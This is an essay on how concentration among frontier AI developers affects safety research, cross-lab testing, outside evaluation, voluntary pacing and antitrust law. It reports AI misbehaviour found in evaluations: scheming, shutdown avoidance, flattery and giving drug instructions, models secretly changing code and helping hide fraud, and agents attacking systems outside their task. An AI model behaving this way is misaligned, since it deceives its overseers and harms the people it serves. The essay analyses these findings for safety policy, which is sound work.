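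Investor-funded developers might also lead on safety because of who their customers are. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, which will pay more for a reliable model. Meta has given many of its models away and has had less to gain from such customers. A good safety grade may therefore partly reflect a company's customers, regardless of its profits or its founders' intentions.

Safety commitments can also lose a company customers. Nolan describes how Anthropic refused to agree that the American military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic challenged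 the label in court, with mixed results, and warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or drop purchases. The refusal probably won Anthropic some admirers, but nobody has shown that their spending made up for the lost business.

A reputation for safety may also make a company compete harder. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to pursue its business interests aggressively. People who think the most careful developer should lead have a moral reason to win as well as a financial one. In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity has much the same effect.

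In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that learning to steer models has some commercial benefits, but that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to concentrate on autonomy risks, the danger that AI systems act against their developers' intentions. He has an interest in presenting this pressure as something his company can't resist, but he was also admitting that customers wouldn't pay for enough of the safety work his company exists to do. He proposed legislation, starting with rules that make developers disclose what they do about safety. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company won't slow down on its own.

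## How concentration affects the variety and checking of safety research

A developer could spend a lot on safety research but put all the money into one approach. When nobody knows which approach will work, the number of different approaches tried matters as well as the total spent.

Suppose four teams each try a different way of detecting deception in AI models, and each has a 20 percent chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) that all four fail, and so a 59 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the methods share a potential flaw that makes them succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 20 percent.

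Most real cases probably fall in between. For example, the teams might all assume that a model's written reasoning is a fairly reliable guide to what it is doing. In every row below, each approach still has a 20 percent chance of success on its own.

| Chance that the shared assumption is right | Each approach's chance if it is right | Chance that at least one of four succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 59% |
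| 50% | 40% | 44% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

If two unrelated approaches to safety each have a 20 percent chance of working, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one works. That is better than the odds for four approaches that all depend on the same assumption, if that assumption has only a 25 percent chance of being right. Frontier developers build similar models, read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so there are probably fewer independent approaches than companies.

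### The case for parallel research

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Richard Nelson (1959) thought it made most sense for a sponsor to pay for several approaches at once when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and early prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reviews an example Nelson published in 1961, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds one or more prototypes, then finishes one, choosing a good design if it has one. The last column adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

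| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Four at once | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the air force from finishing a bad design. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

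Scherer added the last row. Nelson had overlooked the option of trying designs in turn and stopping at the first good one, which costs least if the air force can wait. Scherer found that the more valuable a success is, the more approaches are worth running at the same time. Running several at once suits long-horizon safety research if its results are needed before much more capable models arrive.

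Trying a variety of approaches to safety research is much less useful if nobody can tell which one worked. Engineers can learn which aircraft prototype is good by flying it, but a method for detecting deception could pass every test its inventors thought of and still fail later.

### When one firm can run several approaches itself

Parallel research doesn't require rival firms. In Scherer's most famous example, a single sponsor, the American government, initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb and took four into production. DuPont made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and carried five of them further.

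A dominant firm may fund more approaches than several smaller ones would. Suppose success is worth $1 billion to society, and each approach costs $50 million and has an independent 20 percent chance of success. Each additional approach adds less expected value than the last, because an earlier one may already have succeeded. Funding seven approaches would be best for society. A firm that keeps 60 percent of the benefit would fund four. Two firms that each keep 30 percent, no matter which one succeeds, would fund only one approach between them, because a second would be worth $48 million to either firm, less than its $50 million cost.

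Approaches within one company are usually less independent than approaches in different companies, because they share a research director, a pool of compute and a set of testing tools. If the director is wrong about which ideas are promising, the company may drop the right one entirely. In the atomic bomb project, the ranking of methods for producing bomb material changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Officials considered centrifuges one of the two best methods in December 1941, but canceled the planned centrifuge plant within a year. A government at war could afford to keep the other methods going, and unlike a dominant AI developer, it had no existing product to protect.

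The best evidence that several firms produce more variety than one is the breakup of the Bell System, after which American patents in Bell's fields spread over more categories. But those patents were mostly for commercial inventions, which the newcomers could sell.

### What researchers gain by pooling their work

Separate firms also waste money by duplicating research. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms can easily produce too much of it. Suppose four developers each spend $50 million on the same experiment. If the result was never in doubt, $150 million of that is wasted, but if the result was surprising, the repeats are a useful check.

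Some experiments are also too large for one safety team. Four teams with 2,500 chips each can't run an experiment that needs 10,000 unless they pool their chips. Scherer points out that parallel projects do better when each can learn from the others along the way, which is easier inside one company than between rivals that keep their results secret.

The strongest argument for doing safety research inside a leading developer is access to its most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model trained for long tasks, which failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. An outside researcher could not have found those failures, because only OpenAI had the model.

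Developers can come to rely on the same tests without merging. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists two testing tools, Petri and Bloom, that the company has released for anyone to use. Shared tools save other teams from building their own, but they can also cause those teams to miss the same flaws. If two developers' independent tests each miss a certain flaw 30 percent of the time, both miss it only 9 percent of the time. If they run the same tests with the same weakness, the figure stays at 30 percent.

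### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

A developer's rivals have a reason to look for faults it might prefer not to find, since exposing them may win its customers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. The tests covered four areas:

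| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Whether users can trick it into breaking its safety rules | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Whether it makes up facts | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
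| Whether it schemes against the people it works for | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

Anthropic looked for other faults, including flattering users, helping people do harm, and trying to avoid being shut down, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

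OpenAI and Anthropic each published adverse findings about the other's models, and some about their own. It is less clear how much either company learned. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, although some scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, were less familiar. The overlap could mean that OpenAI's own testing was good, or that the two companies look for similar things.

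The exercise had other limits, most of which OpenAI acknowledged. It covered only models already on sale, so it couldn't have stopped a dangerous release. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the public interface, with some outside safeguards relaxed, and did not examine their internal workings. Some of its trick questions came from people who had been attacking OpenAI's own models, so they may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. An automated grader made mistakes large enough to affect one comparison. The tests were deliberately hard, so they don't show how often the models misbehave in normal use.

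Cooperation was also fragile. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a repost of the Techzine article, says Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* says OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba still called for more such testing.

### What has happened since

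The two companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. It would again have left out unreleased models.

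Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites a report that the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests some possible obstacles. A tester learns where its rival's model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from a rival would also make a developer's legal position much worse if it released the model anyway. These are plausible guesses, and the last would give a developer reason to avoid any tester whose findings it can't control.

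Ehsan also warns that two leading developers could end up approving each other's models while making life harder for smaller ones. This seems more likely in a concentrated market. If only two companies test each other, each knows that a harsh report may bring one in return. (*Whether rivals can agree on safety without merging* covers the legal limits on cooperation.)

Researchers can test a rival's released models without an agreement between the companies. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers, including Anthropic, into simulated jobs. The team included people from Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. The researchers found cases of models secretly changing code and helping a user hide fraud. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which is enough to show that a fault recurs but not to rank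 the models. At the 95 percent confidence level, a model that behaves well in all 20 runs could still misbehave up to about 16 percent of the time. The researchers also adjusted the scenarios to bring out faults in particular models, so a model they had worked on less might look better than it is.

Independent organizations do a growing share of the checking. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that people question both the science and the evaluators' independence. OpenAI's work with external testers helped it take the lead in risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

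Developers may not fix the faults that outside evaluators find. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 percent, they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response. The true rate of neglect is probably lower, because some companies probably fixed problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator. Outsiders can't tell how much lower, which is a weakness in the checking.

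Evaluators would have more influence if developers had to give them access. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body to test models before release. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would go further and require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. But if developers can choose their evaluators, the evaluators may be as lenient as New York's vehicle emissions testing stations.

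### Who may study frontier models

AI developers now largely decide who can check them. In the blog post *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, pgasawa complains that developers choose which evaluators get access, when and for what purpose, and how much to tell the public.

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) extends this objection from evaluation to research in general. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so universities can't build one, and they have very little access to the ones companies build. A handful of companies therefore decide who can work at the frontier and what research they can do. Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem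 was that the company assumed it had the right to decide.

Konwinski argues that safety in medicine and aviation improved because many capable people could challenge accepted ideas and find mistakes. To allow the same in AI, Konwinski proposes a research commons with public and charitable money, large amounts of compute, and access to the best models. The commons would still have fewer resources than the leading companies, but Konwinski hopes this would lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook.

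The main argument against wider access is that it also spreads dangerous capabilities. Konwinski accepts that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that restricting access can therefore seem reasonable. Once people have copied a model, the company that made it can no longer cut off those who misuse it.

How many outsiders to admit depends partly on what they are there to do. Suppose each outside team has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking or misusing a model:

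| Teams with access | Chance of a leak or misuse | Chance of finding a flaw that each team has a 20% chance of spotting | Chance of a breakthrough that each team has a 1% chance of making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 99% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

These figures are invented and hold only if the teams work independently. On these figures, a few dozen carefully chosen teams may be enough to check a model for flaws of ordinary difficulty, so the danger of misuse is a poor reason to deny everyone access. The case for much wider access is stronger for long-horizon research, where any one team is unlikely to succeed, but the danger of misuse also grows there.

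Researchers don't all need the same access. Many can work by sending questions to a model that stays on the company's computers, and some can use open-weight models. Anthropic's blog describes a way to store hazardous knowledge in separate parts of a model that the developer can switch off. This could let more people study a strong model safely, although anyone checking its ability to help with weapons would need those parts switched on.

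The number of developers also affects whether researchers can get access to a model. A researcher who wants to test a general idea can use any frontier model. If each developer independently turns down half of requests for access, the researcher has a 50 percent chance of getting access with one developer and a 94 percent chance with four. But a researcher who suspects a fault in one particular model needs access to that model, and having more developers doesn't help if that one refuses.

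## Whether rivals can agree on safety without merging

Developers could also stay separate and agree to slow down, which would leave customers and researchers several companies to choose from. Whether the agreement lasted would depend on what each developer expected its rivals to do if it cheated.

### When rivals have a reason to hold back

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the level that safety knowledge can handle, but it could then happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good.

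Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival does. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and λ the yearly danger above the threshold, which is constant in the simplest version. Both firms do better by keeping to the threshold together ("pacing") than by racing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

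A firm that paces while its rival races also loses ground to the rival, so it needs a stronger reason. It prefers pacing alone to racing only if

λ > (1 − g)α

For example, suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed:

| Yearly danger above the threshold | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
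| Above 10% | Pacing |

In the middle range, each firm matches what it expects the other to do, whether that is pacing or racing. Talks between developers could therefore matter a great deal, even if nobody could enforce an agreement. Below 5 percent, talking wouldn't help, because each firm would gain by racing whatever the other did.

Waiting too long can also rule out a pause, because existing models remain dangerous during it. If these models pose an 8 percent risk each year and firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years.

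So far each firm can see its rival's progress at once. Real developers use their best models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see what a firm has built. A firm can then speed up in secret. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheat already has a lead, which it keeps until disaster strikes. With the same figures, pacing can survive a delay of up to:

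| Yearly danger | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |

These delays would be shorter for AI, which moves faster than the example. If profits, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, the 2.1 years would shrink to about two and a half months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

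If the danger grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, patient firms are more willing to pace their capability development. This gives some support to the argument that secure profits help safety, though a firm's patience could also come from its owners.

### One developer's restraint, a common rule, or open findings

Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. The table returns to the example of three racing developers, who each put half of their compute into capability research and together run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. It shows what happens when one developer cuts that share, and when a rule makes all three cut it:

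| Share of compute for capability research | Risk if one developer adopts it | Risk if all three must |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

The last row shows the share that would be best for the three developers jointly. A developer that adopts it alone achieves only 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk. Its rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent, but keep racing each other. A share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete halt, which no government is likely to impose. A milder rule that delayed the end of the takeoff period by at most a year would leave the risk at 47 percent.

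Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the joint rule would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion because firms in their model can respond when a rival cheats, whereas developers in Gan's choose one research share for the whole period. Real developers watch and respond to each other, so Gan's conclusion is probably too strong for breaches that rivals can see, though it is more convincing for secret ones.

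In Gan's model, full publication slows developers to the same pace that a common rule would set. If every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, so there is no prize for speed. Each developer's research also moves everyone forward, so each one takes account of all the danger its research adds.

This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A delay gives the publisher a head start, and keeping research private brings back the reason to race. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom the model leaves out. The model also keeps the commercial prize the same size, but in practice newcomers could use the findings too, which would shrink the profits that might have paid for slow research.

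### The letter, the essays and the accord

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing capability work (Amodei, 2026). AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

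The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step resembles Fudenberg and Koh's remedy for hidden capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

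On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
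4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it says governments might later turn the four steps into law. It sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. If the audits made safety research a quarter more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But developers would respond by racing faster, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent.

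The audits could also reassure each company that its rivals weren't secretly speeding up, an effect Gan's model leaves out. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may never see them.

Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own, although its prospectus had suggested it wouldn't. Lotz (2026) reported the change on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

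Gan's figures imply that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 74 percent if that delay carried through to all of Anthropic's later models and rivals didn't react. The same delay at all three developers would lower it to about 72 percent.

Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning of trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

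In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of frontier development. Parekh notes that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic adopted. Gan's model would roughly predict this gap, since a developer can accept a longer delay when its rivals must accept it too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI also wants to pace frontier development.

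### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without asking whether a particular agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

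Developers that test each other's models, share accident reports or adopt a common testing standard can still decide for themselves what to sell and when. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most such cooperation. A joint slowdown is legally riskier because it resembles a restriction on output. Every participant's customers wait longer for better models, and they can't switch to a rival that kept working.

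The legal risk also depends on how the developers arrange a pause. Felstead considers four arrangements, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, for stopping work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because courts may treat it as illegal *per se* |
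| Developers hire the same auditor, and each promises to pause when any of them fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| A law requires the pause | None |

A joint pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because the rule of reason does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said they had to stop competing because competition was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

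Joint research has more protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge contractual research ventures and standard-setting bodies by the rule of reason. If they notify the government, they can also limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times that amount. But the act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the sale of products, so it probably doesn't cover pauses. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time, and are open to review.

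Felstead also favors a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute. The bill would let developers share information about the risks of frontier models and help each other address them, much as a 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

Official guidance would be quicker than a new law. From 2000 until December 2024, federal guidelines presumed that most collaborations were lawful if the partners together had no more than 20 percent of the market. The leading AI developers would have been too large to qualify. In a concentrated market, a few large companies can reach an agreement more easily but have more trouble defending it in court.

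Guidance also can't stop private lawsuits. In September 2026, four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The suit alleges harm to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

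Public support for slowing down isn't an agreement to do it, and the plaintiffs may well lose. But the suit gives executives a reason to say less to each other, which is unfortunate if the danger lies in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where developers need to convince one another that they will hold back.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law needs to change. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) the harder question of whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

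### Whether safety rules would protect the leaders

The Trump administration sees the AI companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. When an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, economists call it regulatory capture.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but offer their own plan for structuring safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports a related complaint from smaller developers, who were unhappy that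 federal rules stayed private while the largest companies discussed them at the White House.

The critics have a good point that required audits burden small developers more. If an audit costs $50 million, a developer with Anthropic's sales would spend less than a tenth of a percent of its annual revenue on it, while a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would spend half. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

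A limit on the pace of AI development could protect the leaders more directly. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the limit is on how much each developer may improve its models each year, the leader stays in front. But if the law caps how capable any model may be until safety catches up, the leader has to wait while its rivals close the gap. Companies that want to protect their lead should therefore prefer the annual limit. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy works more like the cap, since the leader eventually pauses and the follower keeps going.

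The main reply to the critics is that a rule can help the companies that ask for it and still make AI safer, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Anthropic's delay is modest evidence that the company is sincere, although its share price rose, which suggests that the delay may not have cost it much. Lawmakers don't have to determine the companies' motives. They can reject an open-ended exemption and write the limit themselves, which would also remove the antitrust problem.

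The drawback of relying on political institutions is that they are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

### Who would pay for slow research

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but someone still has to fund their work, and rivals could share the cost. In the earlier example of a $1 billion safety project, each of three developers gained $0.5 billion, so none would fund it alone. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $333 million for a net gain of $167 million, the same result a merger would have produced. Each would still prefer to let the other two pay, so they would need a binding contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already supports independent research through its AI Safety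 Fund.

Neither a monopolist nor a joint fund would pay for the $3 billion version of the project, although it is worth $10 billion to society. A government could pay for it with taxes. If each dollar of tax does another 30 cents of damage to the economy, the project costs $3.9 billion in all, and society still gains $6.1 billion.

Public research could also make it easier for rivals to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes racing less attractive because developers give up less by waiting. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the dividing lines in the first table would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2.5 and 5 percent. Racing would then no longer be a stable outcome at a yearly danger of 6 percent.

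A public developer that put safety before speed would have to spend about $40 billion a year to match Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure. That is more than four times the 2024 budget of the National Science Foundation. Researchers could then study a frontier model without asking a company's permission.

It is less certain that a public developer would also make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that it could reduce the risk. But if it stayed cautiously behind while private companies raced ahead, it would not reduce the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger depends only on the most capable firm. If it tried to keep up, it could add another competitor to the race. Officials who had spent $40 billion a year on a training method might also be reluctant to hear that the method was unsafe.

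Grants to independent researchers avoid that conflict and cost far less. $1 billion would support a thousand researchers for a year at $1 million each, including compute. Money alone wouldn't give them access to the companies' unreleased models, but a law could require developers to admit publicly funded researchers on the same terms as the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes.
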